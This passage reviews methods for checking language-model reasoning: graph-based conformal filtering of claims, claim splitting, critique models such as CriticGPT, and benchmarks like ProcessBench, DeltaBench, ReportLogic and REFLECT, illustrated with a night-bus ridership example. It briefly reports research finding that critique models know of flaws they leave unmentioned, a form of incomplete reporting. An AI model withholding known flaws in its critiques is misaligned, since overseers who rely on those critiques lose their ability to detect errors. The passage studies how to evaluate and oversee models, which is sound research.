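The arrows come from a *deducibility graph*, which GPT-4o draws after GPT-4 has split the answer into claims. GPT-4 also writes five other answers to the same question. A claim's risk is the share of those answers that don't contain it, so a claim in four of the five has a risk of 0.2.

The program then picks a risk threshold, deletes every claim above it, and deletes any remaining claim that has lost a premise. Here is a correct version of the ridership calculation with made-up risks and a threshold of 0.5:

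| Claim | Rests on | Risk | Separate filtering | Filtering with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The north has 10,000 residents | | 0.2 | Keep | Keep |
| B. 30% of the north's residents ride | | 0 | Keep | Keep |
| C. The south has 40,000 residents | | 0.6 | Delete | Delete |
| D. 10% of the south's residents ride | | 0.2 | Keep | Keep |
| E. 3,000 people in the north ride | A, B | 0.2 | Keep | Keep |
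| F. 4,000 people in the south ride | C, D | 0.4 | Keep | Delete |
| G. 14% of the town's residents ride | A, C, E, F | 0.4 | Keep | Delete |

Filtering each claim separately leaves a correct percentage that a reader can't verify. When the filter uses the graph, deleting the south's population also removes both conclusions that depend on it.

Even with the graph, the risk scores can miss an invalid inference that GPT-4 repeats across answers. If GPT-4 averaged the two rates in all five of the other answers, "20% of residents ride" would have a risk of 0, so any threshold that kept the rates would keep it too.

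### How to set the threshold, and what it guarantees

Suppose people have examined 19 earlier answers and found each one's *breaking point*, the lowest threshold at which the surviving text includes a false or unsupported claim. To allow errors in 10% of filtered answers, the program sets the threshold just below the second-lowest breaking point.

If a new question comes from the same source as the others, its breaking point is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order. Ignoring ties, an error gets through only if that breaking point comes first or second, which has a 2 ÷ 20 = 10% chance.

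This procedure is called *conformal prediction*. If α is the allowed error rate, the chance that a filtered answer has coherent factuality is at least 1 − α. With n calibration answers, the chance is also at most 1 − α + 1 ÷ (n + 1), if the graphs are good enough and every unfiltered answer contains an error. Here the two limits are 90% and 95%.

The guarantee holds on average across questions, so a particular answer may have less than a 90% chance of being free of errors. The filter could succeed on nearly all the easy questions and fail on many of the hard ones. The guarantee also requires new questions to resemble the calibration questions, so a threshold set on mathematics problems comes with no guarantee for reports on bus services.

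The guarantee also doesn't cover what the filter deletes, so an empty answer would satisfy it. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues set α at 10%, only 64% of the filtered solutions without errors still contained a correct final answer, the same share as with Mohri and Hashimoto's method.

On MATH, the filter reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping nearly 80% of the claims, and 85% coherent factuality while keeping nearly 90% of them. The older method missed its targets when judged by this stricter standard. On FELM, a set of reasoning problems in words, the results were slightly off target.

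Filtered solutions can also help a model make fewer errors on a second attempt. The model's original error rate was 28%. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues set α at 5% and asked the model to complete its own filtered solutions, the rate fell to 10%, compared with 26% when they used the older filter.

The method suits some arguments better than others. Rubin-Toles and colleagues assume that more correct information never undermines a deducible claim. This assumption, called monotonicity, holds for the 14% figure but not for the claim about road injuries, because the news about the speed limit weakens that claim.

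### An extension to scientific text

Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, apply coherent factuality to science. Their system checks each claim as a model writes it, using both a second model's judgment and rules such as the conservation of energy. If a claim fails, the system returns to the claims it has verified and tries a different continuation. The system adds arrows to the graph as the answer grows.

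On PhyX, a set of physics problems with pictures, they report that with α set to 10%, 50.1% of the system's answers were correct and 91.7% were scientifically valid, compared with 45.8% and 76.8% for GPT-4. They also report keeping 80% of claims at a target of 90%.

These results are weak evidence for the graph. The system runs on Doubao, so comparing it with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of the method. A version without the graph did better on PhyX, with 53.1% correct and 92.1% valid. The paper also gives GPT-4's accuracy on PhyX as 43.5% in one place and 45.8% in another. Some passages closely repeat the paper by Rubin-Toles and colleagues, and a sentence about failing to draw graphs for biographies is identical.

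### Listing relations before splitting a sentence

If the splitter drops a "because", the graph can't include the causal claim it expressed. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with a method called DAD, described in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*.

For each sentence, a model first determines whether there is anything to check, then rewrites the sentence so that it makes sense alone. Before splitting the sentence into separate claims, the model lists the relations those claims must preserve, such as cause, time, comparison and who said what. For "road injuries fell by a quarter because the night buses began", the list would include a causal relation, so the claims should include "the start of the night buses caused the fall in road injuries".

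Magomere and colleagues trained a small Llama model to do this. It learned from examples by a much larger model, and then from rewards for well-formed claims that led a fact-checking model to the right verdict. They tested it in six settings, including biographies and answers from Microsoft Copilot:

| Splitter | Claims per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| VeriScore, which extracts only checkable claims | 8.3 | 69.8 |
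| DAD instructions, no training | 7.8 | 69.2 |
| DAD, trained | 8.1 | 71.8 |

Without training, a model given the instructions did slightly worse than VeriScore, even though the instructions included the list of relations. The improvement may therefore come mainly from the training. Magomere and colleagues didn't test the method with and without the list, so we can't tell how much the list contributes.

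Three of the researchers also rated how 25 responses had been split into claims, without knowing which method had produced each split. They rated DAD's claims highly. FActScore's claims were about as complete but overlapped heavily, and some were trivial, such as a claim that a certain date is a date.

DAD works on one sentence at a time, though the model also receives two sentences on either side, so it could miss a relation that runs across a paragraph. The tests included no multi-hop claims, where links between facts matter most. *A Graph-based Verification Framework for Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a case where splitting a claim about a producer made it unclear who "the man" was. Its method keeps such links by storing people, things and their relations in a graph.

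Even when a split preserves the causal claim, the checker may still misjudge it.

### When an arrow is missing or invented

A language model usually draws the graph, and its mistakes affect every later check. If it left out the arrow from the south's population to the 4,000 people who ride there, PARC would hide the population from the checker, which might then reject a correct number. The filter might delete the population but keep the 4,000. If the model instead added a false arrow from the safety award to the correct ridership figure of 14%, deleting the award would delete that figure too.

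The more common mistake varies between tests. In the PARC experiments, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o added unnecessary premises more often than they missed real ones. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) checked 200 inferences that a model had extracted from solutions to logic puzzles. The model had recorded 75.5% of them correctly, and most of the others lacked a premise. If its mistakes were independent, it would record ten inferences in a row correctly only about 6% of the time (0.755¹⁰ ≈ 0.06).

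Rubin-Toles and colleagues compared ten of GPT-4o's graphs with ones they had drawn by hand. Turning one into the other took 1.8 changes on average, and all ten were good enough for their method. Llama 3.1 70B's graphs needed 10.7 changes on average, and only four of the ten were good enough. GPT-4o had more trouble with long solutions. For biographies, the graphs made no sense and contained circles, because most facts about a person don't follow from other facts. A report on bus services would probably fall in between, with many independent facts and a few conclusions.

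These mistakes did little to reduce PARC's accuracy in mathematics. On MATH, GPT-4o identified errors with 76.8% accuracy when it had o1-preview's premises and 76.5% when it used its own. The largest gap for GPT-4o was on another set of problems, MetaMathQA, where the figures were 82.9% and 79.4%.

The conformal guarantee of at least 1 − α doesn't depend on good graphs either. If the graphs are bad, the calibration answers tend to break at lower thresholds, so the filter becomes stricter and deletes more. But the guarantee does require people to judge the surviving text directly. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also used a less laborious method, in which annotators judged each claim on the assumption that its recorded premises were true. With that method, an arrow missing from the graph can make the calibration wrong. They labeled FELM only this way, which may explain why its results were off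 target.

Researchers have proposed partial remedies. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) prompts the model to rate its confidence in each arrow and to omit any below 0.3. In *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026), a program connects every smaller claim to the original one. This leaves no claim isolated, but because the arrow is always there, it doesn't show whether the smaller claim is relevant.

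Software can check a graph's form. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) recommends using an ordinary program rather than a language model to find faults such as circles and arrows to claims that don't exist. It also warns that a property will go unchecked if the graph's format doesn't include it. For example, if the format had no place for competing explanations, the check would not cover the speed limit.

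The graphs in *CompareDR* (2026) cover whole reports and include rebuttals and qualifications as well as support. The prompt forbids inventing missing reasoning, which should prevent the model from repairing a bad argument while recording it. If a report mentioned the speed limit, the graph could link it to the causal claim as an objection. But the bus answer doesn't mention the speed limit, so an accurate graph of that answer would omit it too. PARC has the same problem because it looks for premises only among earlier steps, and none of the nine facts can settle whether the buses reduced injuries.

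A system can record some of the links between facts and conclusions as it writes, so that it doesn't have to guess them later. *VeriGraph* (2026) links each number in a report to the calculation that produced it. In one report on payments, it links an overall fraud rate of 7.79% to the average of a column that marks fraudulent disputes. If the chatbot had kept such a record, a reader could have looked up the 20% and found (30% + 10%) ÷ 2, but would still have had to notice that the districts differ in size.

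## What do critique models catch?

A claim graph shows that the claim about road injuries rests on a start date and two injury counts, but not why those facts are too weak to support it. A *critique model* reads an answer and describes in words what is wrong with it, sometimes adding a verdict such as a score.

If a process reward model gives the claim about injuries only a score, such as 0.2, an editor knows which sentence to look at but not whether to correct a number, find another source or soften the wording.

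### What a useful critique contains

A useful critique of an inference quotes the conclusion, names the premises it rests on, and states the warrant that is missing or false. For the causal claim about the night buses, it might read:

> The answer concludes that "the night buses cut road injuries by a quarter" because the buses began in March 2023 and the town had 200 road injuries in 2022 and 150 in 2024. This follows only if nothing else that affects road injuries changed between those years, and the answer gives no reason to believe that. A lower speed limit, for example, could also explain the fall. The facts support the weaker conclusion that injuries fell by a quarter after the buses began and that the buses may have contributed.

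The reader can use the quotation to find the sentence and the list of premises to confirm that each one is true. Any disagreement must then be about the step from the premises to the conclusion. The warrant shows that the next thing to check is whether anything else changed on the town's roads.

A critic could write this without verifying that the town lowered a speed limit. It only has to detect that the answer doesn't rule out other causes.

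Critiques can also be useless or wrong. "The answer needs stronger evidence" is useless because it fits almost any answer. A critique that says "The town lowered its speed limit, so the buses had no effect" makes an inference error of its own, since both changes may have helped.

### Training a critic

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to criticize summaries, using *behavioural cloning*, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Some of these flaws occurred naturally in summaries written by models and by people. Others were in summaries that people had deliberately made misleading, which is closer to the problem of true facts that support a false impression.

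Larger models wrote more helpful critiques and could improve their own summaries using critiques of them. But Saunders and colleagues also found signs that even large models have relevant knowledge that they don't express in their critiques. For example, a model might reliably rate an answer that gives the town's ridership as 14% higher than one that gives 20%, but never mention the sizes of the districts when asked what is wrong with the 20%. An answer may therefore be unsound even if a critique model reports no errors, so the lack of criticism is only weak evidence that the answer is sound.

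Another method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used this method to train OpenAI's CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model that critiques computer code.

On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. The critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", even though most of those tasks didn't involve code.

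The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to "correct" good code. Teams of a person and a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people who reviewed code with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time. Both this figure and the 63% come from comparisons in which 50% would mean no difference, so neither is the share of bugs found.

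The benefit of pairing might be smaller for reports. A programmer can often test whether a bug is real by running the code, but there is no such test for whether the buses reduced injuries.

A model can also judge critiques in place of people. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) includes a prompt instructing a model to compare two critiques of a summary for accuracy, clarity and constructiveness, and to ignore their length and order. These criteria are sensible, but a critique of an imaginary flaw could still be clear and constructive.

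### Stating the hidden premise

*MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of whether a model can state a bad warrant. It contains 184 arguments that cite real research in support of false health claims, collected from articles by the fact-checking organisation HealthFeedback. Each argument has an accurate premise from a study and between one and five gaps in its reasoning, for a total of 435 gaps.

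In one example, the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures Covid-19 is based on a study that accurately reported that chloroquine reduced infection with a coronavirus. The study used cells in a laboratory and the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak. The claim therefore depends on the hidden premises that what works in cells works in people and that the virus that causes Covid-19 responds like the earlier one.

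For each gap, a model reads the claim, the accurate premise and the fact from the study that exposes the gap, such as its use of cell cultures. It must then state the hidden premise and assign it to one of nine classes of fallacy. The premise about cells is classed as a fallacy of composition, which assumes that what is true of a part is true of the whole.

Missci treats the warrant as an unstated premise. Hitchcock would reject this treatment, but it does little harm here because the model has to label the premise as fallacious, so a reader is unlikely to mistake it for one of the facts.

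Glockner and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Llama 2 on 154 of the arguments. Some prompts defined each fallacy and others gave its logical form, such as "A is part of B and has property X, so B has property X". The researchers also examined 240 of the responses by hand to estimate how often the stated premise really bridged the gap:

| Model and prompt | Right class, share of gaps | At least one right class, share of arguments | Premise bridges the gap |
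|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, definitions | 31.7% | 57.1% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4, logical forms | 29.2% | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Llama 2 70B, definitions | 22.3% | 41.6% | 23.3% |
| Llama 2 70B, logical forms | 19.3% | 37.7% | 16.7% |
| Random class | 13.1% | 26.4% | |

GPT-4 was much better at stating the hidden premise than at classifying it. The statement matters more to someone correcting an answer, who can use an objection like "This assumes that a drug that works in cells also works in people" even if GPT-4 misclassifies the premise.

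People also find it hard to agree on the classes. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.52 among the annotators, and each annotator found only 72.5% of the gaps in an argument on average. Several classes often fit the same gap. For instance, one claim applied a finding about the coronavirus's spike protein to vaccines. A critic could object that the claim confuses two kinds of spike protein, or that it wrongly assumes they behave alike, and Missci accepts either objection.

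The models had two advantages that a critic of a chatbot's answer would lack. They received the fact that exposed each gap, which is like telling a critic of the bus answer about the speed limit. They were also told that every argument was bad, so the test couldn't measure false alarms.

### Real studies and true claims

Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024) later removed some of this help in *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* by replacing the short summaries in Missci with passages from the studies themselves. Their new collection, MissciPlus, covers 114 of the arguments, and they used 84 for their main tests.

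The models still received the right passages, but they now had to work out which details undermined the claim. A gap counted as found only if one of a model's five best attempts named the right class and stated a premise that bridged the gap. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo found 30% to 33% of the gaps with the summaries and 21% to 25% with the real passages. These figures are approximate because another model judged whether the premises matched, and it was right only about 80% of the time.

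In preliminary experiments with health claims, the models found fallacies in 85% to 99% of the false claims and 78% to 99% of the true ones. The high rate for true claims is probably due in large part to the prompts, which asked which fallacies applied, not whether any did.

A critic with a high rate of false alarms would be useless for checking a long report. Suppose a report has twenty conclusions, one of them invalid, and a critic flags 90% of invalid conclusions and 80% of valid ones. It would probably catch the invalid conclusion but also flag about fifteen valid ones (0.8 × 19 ≈ 15). A fair test needs valid arguments as well as invalid ones, and critics must be able to answer that nothing is wrong.

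Without a prompt to look for fallacies, the models made the opposite mistake. Glockner and colleagues asked them whether each claim was true, first from memory and then with the passages from the misrepresented study:

| Model | False claims called true, from memory | Same, with passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.6% | 27.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.6% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.3% | 44.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 23.8% |

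The passages didn't support the claims, but they made every model more likely to accept the claims as true. When answering from memory, the models may have benefited from fact-checking articles in their training data. Those articles wouldn't help with a new claim about a bus service.

These models are several generations old, and newer ones may do much better on both tests.

### The eight dimensions of ReportLogic

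ReportLogic, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, applies critique to whole reports. Its aim is for a reader to be able to trace, understand and verify how a report reaches its conclusions. The table shows its eight dimensions and how well three annotators agreed on each, measured by Fleiss' kappa. They used either general definitions or criteria that a model had written for the particular pair of reports:

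| Dimension | What the annotators check | General criteria | Fitted criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task alignment and claim clarity | The report takes a clear position on the question | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Global coherence | Each section contributes to the overall argument | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Internal consistency | Definitions, premises and numbers are compatible | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Concept introduction and transition | New ideas have enough background | 0.73 | 0.76 |
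| Local coherence | Neighbouring passages build on each other | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Evidence sufficiency and relevance | Specific evidence supports the main claims | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Warrants and causal reasoning | The link from evidence to conclusion is explicit, and causal claims are appropriate | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Qualifiers and counterpoints | Conclusions have suitable limits and mention alternatives | 0.67 | 0.74 |

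The causal claim about the night buses would do badly on warrants, and probably on evidence and qualifiers too.

General criteria alone raised kappa for the overall verdict from 0.37 to 0.67, close to the 0.71 that annotators reached with fitted criteria. The fitted criteria made no difference on warrants, perhaps because the general definition was already clear enough.

Contradictions can be hard to spot in a long report, which may explain the low agreement on internal consistency. In one report on Chinese society, four groups made up 1%, 10%, 45% and about 25% of all households. A fifth group, described as "the lower half of 75%", had 80 million households, about 25% of the total implied by the report's other figures. These five shares add up to about 106%, but a reader has to do the arithmetic to notice.

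Zhao and colleagues also wrote critiques of several bad reports, and one shows how to deal with a missing warrant. They quote the report's claim that the growth of the biomedical industry has increased demand for devices that break open cells, and object that the report doesn't explain how one leads to the other. They then give an example of the missing chain: a larger industry processes more samples, laboratories can no longer break open cells fast enough, and they buy more devices. An editor who read this would know what to add, or what to check before leaving the claim in.

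### LogicJudge

Human annotators received about $28 per comparison, so Zhao and colleagues trained a model called LogicJudge to do the same work more cheaply. It reads two reports on the same question, compares them on each of the eight dimensions with a short justification, and picks the better report or declares a tie.

LogicJudge's training examples came from o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers kept a pair of reports only if all three models agreed on the winner and still chose it when the order was reversed. LogicJudge first learned to imitate these models' comparisons. In a second stage, it received a reward of 1 for the right verdict, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format.

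The rewards in this second stage don't depend on the justifications, so LogicJudge would still receive the full reward if it chose the right report but gave a bad reason. High agreement on verdicts therefore doesn't show that its critiques are correct.

The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with those of human annotators on questions from research benchmarks, the Chinese site Zhihu and the English-language site Quora. The judge got credit only if it chose the same report as the annotators whichever of the two was shown first. Random guessing would earn credit about a quarter of the time.

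| Judge | Research benchmarks (102 pairs) | Zhihu (1,170 pairs) | Quora (300 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicJudge | 74.5% | 75.0% | 73.0% |
| Majority vote of o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 73.6% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 73.5% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, extended reasoning | 65.7% | 41.9% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.6% | 70.8% | 34.0% |

LogicJudge had the highest score on all three sets, but its lead was small. On the research benchmarks, it beat Qwen3-Max by a single pair. Its main advantage was consistency, since several general models did well on one set and badly on another. Extended reasoning didn't reliably help, and it made Gemini 2.5 Pro much worse on Zhihu.

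These scores are for overall quality, so a judge could agree with the annotators because one report was better organised, without noticing an invalid inference in either report.

### Planted defects

To test whether a judge could detect specific defects, Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro plant one in a copy of each of 300 reports, such as a contradiction or a missing justification for a step in a causal argument. Two annotators kept a copy only if the defect affected just the intended dimension, left the rest of the report almost unchanged, and was noticeable without being absurd. The judge then compared each remaining copy with its original, and failed if it preferred the copy on that dimension or rated the two equal.

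DeepSeek-V3 failed most often on nearly every dimension, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max failed much less. Although o3 was designed for reasoning, it failed relatively often on warrants and local coherence. But when it did penalize a copy, it was better than most judges at identifying the right dimension.

Zhao and colleagues suggest, only as a plausible explanation, that o3 overlooked missing warrants because it supplied them itself. A reasoning model tries to make sense of a report, so it may fill in the missing step and then judge the repaired argument instead of the one on the page. One could test this by having o3 write down how it gets from the evidence to each conclusion and checking whether its steps include the warrants that the researchers removed.

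If the explanation is right, the habit of supplying missing warrants would do more harm in some cases than in others. An argument can be sound without stating its warrant, as in "It is raining, so there are clouds overhead". A judge that supplied this warrant would be right to accept the inference, though the report would still fail ReportLogic's test of explicitness. In the night bus example, the missing warrant is that nothing else affected injuries. That is false, so a judge that supplied it would accept a bad conclusion, much as belief bias can lead human readers to do.

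Another test altered reports without changing their logic. Gemini 2.5 Pro lengthened them by repeating points, added headings and numbering, labelled existing statements as "evidence", or spelled out existing causal links with words such as "because" and "therefore". A good judge should not prefer the altered report. Extra length swayed judges most consistently, and headings and "evidence" labels also swayed some of them. LogicJudge resisted most of these changes but was still vulnerable to length.

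### REFLECT

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used the same idea in *Time to REFLECT* to test judges of research agents' reports and the work behind them. A model edited a good piece of work to introduce one specific failure, and two annotators checked the result. The set, REFLECT, has 472 pairs of original and edited versions.

The judges scored each version separately on several dimensions. They were correct if the original got a strictly higher total:

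| Kind of failure | Pairs | Best judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning during the research | 140 | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Use of tools | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

Some well-known models did much worse. On the reasoning failures, GPT-5.4 scored 37.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 19.3%.

A tie also counted as a failure, so these figures don't mean that the judges usually preferred the damaged version. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on reasoning, which would be almost impossible by guessing, so it presumably gave both versions the same score nearly every time. Ties are likely when an edit affects one step of a long piece of work and the judge scores the whole piece.

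The "reasoning" failures are repeating the same searches, failing to notice gaps in search results, omitting relevant evidence and inventing evidence, so they are also not inference errors in the usual sense. The best judge did better on failure to notice gaps (57.5%) than on omitted or invented evidence (38.0%).

Inference errors fit better under "incoherence" in the final report, which covers gaps in reasoning as well as contradictions, unclear transitions and poor organisation. In one example, a report recommends one way of modelling traffic when congestion is predictable and another when a delivery fleet's own routes affect congestion. The edited version swaps the two methods, so neither suits its conditions. GPT-OSS-120B was again the best judge and scored 65.5% on incoherence, but this is only 19 of 29 pairs.

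Another category of error in the final reports is conclusions without enough evidence, which would include the claim that the buses cut injuries. The main results combine this category with bad citations and invented facts, and the best score for all three was 51.8%.

Wang, He and colleagues also tested whether judges did better if they wrote a short analysis, a simple form of critique, before scoring. When the judges had explicit criteria, this mostly helped stronger models assess final reports. Its effect was mixed when they assessed the research process, which requires keeping track of many steps.

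Showing the judges the edited step or passage on its own helped more. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.7% on reasoning and from 38.0% to 55.3% on final reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24.1% to 55.4% on reasoning and from 32.5% to 56.9% on final reports. But the researchers had already picked out the place with the failure. A checker of a new report would have to examine every passage and could raise a false alarm on each one. Some failures, such as a report gradually drifting away from the question, were also easier to spot in the whole work.

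## Which does better, step grading or critique?

Judges in the REFLECT study usually found faults more easily in a single passage than in a whole report. That seems to favour step grading, though a critique model can also work through an answer one step at a time. In mathematics, the best general models prompted as critics have beaten process reward models at finding errors. Their lead may come mostly from their size or reasoning ability, since one small model did far better after training as a step grader than it did as a critic.

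### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of checker on 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from school exercises to Olympiad questions. A checker has to name the earliest wrong step or say that every step is correct. Steps after the first error don't count because it is often unclear whether to call them wrong. For example, if a solution miscalculates x as 2 instead of 3, the next line can be valid algebra and still be useless.

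Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three experts gave the same answer, so the most disputed cases are missing. The experts could consult a reference solution, which the models didn't have.

A wrong step can be a slip, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing justification. The labels don't distinguish between these, so the scores don't show how many invalid inferences a checker finds.

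As in LSR-Ben, the score is the harmonic mean of the checker's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a checker can't do well by approving everything. On the school problems, the small model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct approved every sound solution but located only 15.5% of the errors, so it scored 26.8%.

The table gives average scores over four problem sets, followed by the two kinds of result on Omni-MATH, a set of very hard problems. A false alarm occurs when the checker claims to find a wrong step in a sound solution.

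| Checker | Average score | Errors located, Omni-MATH | False alarms, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Process reward models* | | | |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 14.2% | 27.0% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 14.0% | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 29.8% | 13.7% |
| *General models as critics* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 36.6% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 45.2% | 34.4% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 | 55.7% | 32.0% |
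| o1-mini | 87.9 | 74.8% | 8.3% |

These four critics all beat the graders, but many smaller general models did badly. Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 5.1.

The fairest comparison uses one model in both roles. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct averaged 19.9 when prompted as a critic. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, the same model trained further as a grader on the human labels in PRM800K, averaged 56.5. The low critic score might reflect the model's specialization in solving problems, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a more general model of the same size, scored only 32.6 as a critic.

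Zheng and colleagues suggest that critics do better because they can reason at length before judging a step. They also blame the labeling method behind Math-Shepherd and similar graders, which counts a step as good if continuations from it reach the right answer. On hard problems, reaching the right answer is poor evidence that a step is good. Of the Omni-MATH solutions with a correct final answer, 51.8% contained a wrong step, compared with 3.5% for the school problems.

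The open models also had eight attempts at critiquing each solution, and the researchers took the most common verdict. GPT-4o and o1-mini had one attempt each. QwQ's average fell from 71.5 with eight attempts to 49.1 with one, which is below the best grader's average. However, the single attempt also used a setting that removes randomness from the wording, which may not suit a reasoning model. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct averaged 58.5 with one attempt, only slightly lower than with eight.

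Step graders have improved since 2024. When Sun and colleagues ran ProcessBench in 2026, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general model, scored 83.4. The gap between the best grader and the best general model was about 5 points, compared with 31 in the original study. But o1-mini's score in the original study was higher than both of these, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on which general models a study includes.

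Better labels probably explain part of the improvement. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had the best overall ProcessBench score of the graders compared, which the paper links to that model's large supply of step labels. A grader trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly. The paper's own grader beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by 4.2% on one set of problems.

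### DeltaBench

The solutions in ProcessBench are short, averaging fewer than ten steps. A *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, can be much longer. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a benchmark of 1,236 chains of thought from reasoning models. They cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, and average about 4,400 tokens. That is very roughly 3,300 English words, about the length of a short research report.

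GPT-4 grouped the steps of each chain into sections, about 16 on average, and graduates in the relevant subjects marked every section that contained an error. A critic had to list all the wrong sections, not just the first. For the process reward models, the researchers flagged any section that scored more than one standard deviation below the average.

Recall is the share of wrong sections that a checker flagged, and precision is the share of flagged sections that were wrong. These are some of the results:

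| Checker | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1, general reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2% | 37.4% | 40.8 | 42.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.9% | 35.4% | 37.8 | 46.4 |
| GPT-4o | 36.5% | 32.5% | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 30.3% | 35.0% | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 32.7% | 28.4 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 28.2% | 29.4% | 26.4 | 35.8 |
| o1-mini | 22.9% | 22.9% | 19.9 | 26.9 |

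The best critic beat the best process reward model again, but nearly two thirds of the sections the critic flagged were sound. Only six of the 17 general models outscored Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The other 11 included o1-mini, which had easily won on ProcessBench. A critic that is good at finding the first error in a short solution may therefore be bad at finding all the errors in a long one.

The cutoff may have put the graders at a disadvantage, because it depends on how their scores are spread rather than on how many sections are wrong. If the scores followed a normal curve, the cutoff would flag about 16% of sections whether 5% or 40% of them contained errors.

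The researchers also ranked the sections by score, which doesn't require a cutoff. The section that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored lowest was wrong 49% of the time, compared with 13% and 9% for two Llama-based graders. Its five lowest-scoring sections contained 83% of the errors, counting at most five errors per chain. But the figure for the worst grader was still 65%, so reading any five sections of a fairly short chain may find many of the errors.

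Critics did clearly worse on chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000 to 3,000. The process reward models' performance varied less with length, apparently because they grade one section at a time, but their average score was still lower than the critics'.

Most models were best at finding calculation errors and worst at finding strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36% for calculation and 23% for strategy. Averaging the ridership rates of two unequal districts is arguably a strategy error, since the arithmetic is correct.

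Reasoning models were also worse at criticizing their own work. DeepSeek-R1's score was 36% lower on its own chains than on those of other models. A different model may therefore give a better critique of a chatbot's answer than the chatbot itself would.

These results come from early 2025, and current models may do much better. The researchers selected chains that were likely to contain errors, so we can't tell how often a checker would wrongly flag a sound chain.

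### Graders that write a rationale

In both benchmarks, most of the graders and critics differ in size and training as well as in method. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) came closer to a controlled comparison in *ScalePRM* by training copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on solutions to the same 8,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to write only "correct" or "incorrect" for each step, and another to write a rationale before each verdict.

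Here is what different checkers might produce for the claim that 20% of residents ride the night buses:

| Checker | Possible output |
|---|---|
| Process reward model that gives scores | 0.2 |
| Verdict-only grader | Incorrect |
| Rationale-first grader | This averages 30% and 10%, but the south has four times as many residents as the north. Incorrect |
| Critique model that gives no verdict | The ridership figure treats the two districts as if they were the same size |

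A rationale-first grader is both a step grader and a critique model, so the experiment partly compares two output formats. It doesn't compare grading each step with criticizing an answer as a whole.

The verdict-only grader scored 67.5 on ProcessBench and the rationale-first grader 65.7. Rahman and colleagues also trained both kinds on five other versions of the labels, and the verdict-only grader scored higher every time, by 1.6 to 4.1 points. Writing reasons evidently didn't help these graders locate errors. The result might differ for graders built on reasoning models, which the experiment didn't include.

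The order reversed when the researchers used the graders to train a smaller model to solve problems, rewarding it when the grader approved its solution. The smaller model's average accuracy on six sets of problems rose from 34.5% to 44.1% with the verdict-only grader and to 47.4% with the rationale-first grader. The difference between the graders is small, and on two of the sets it amounts to one problem out of 30.

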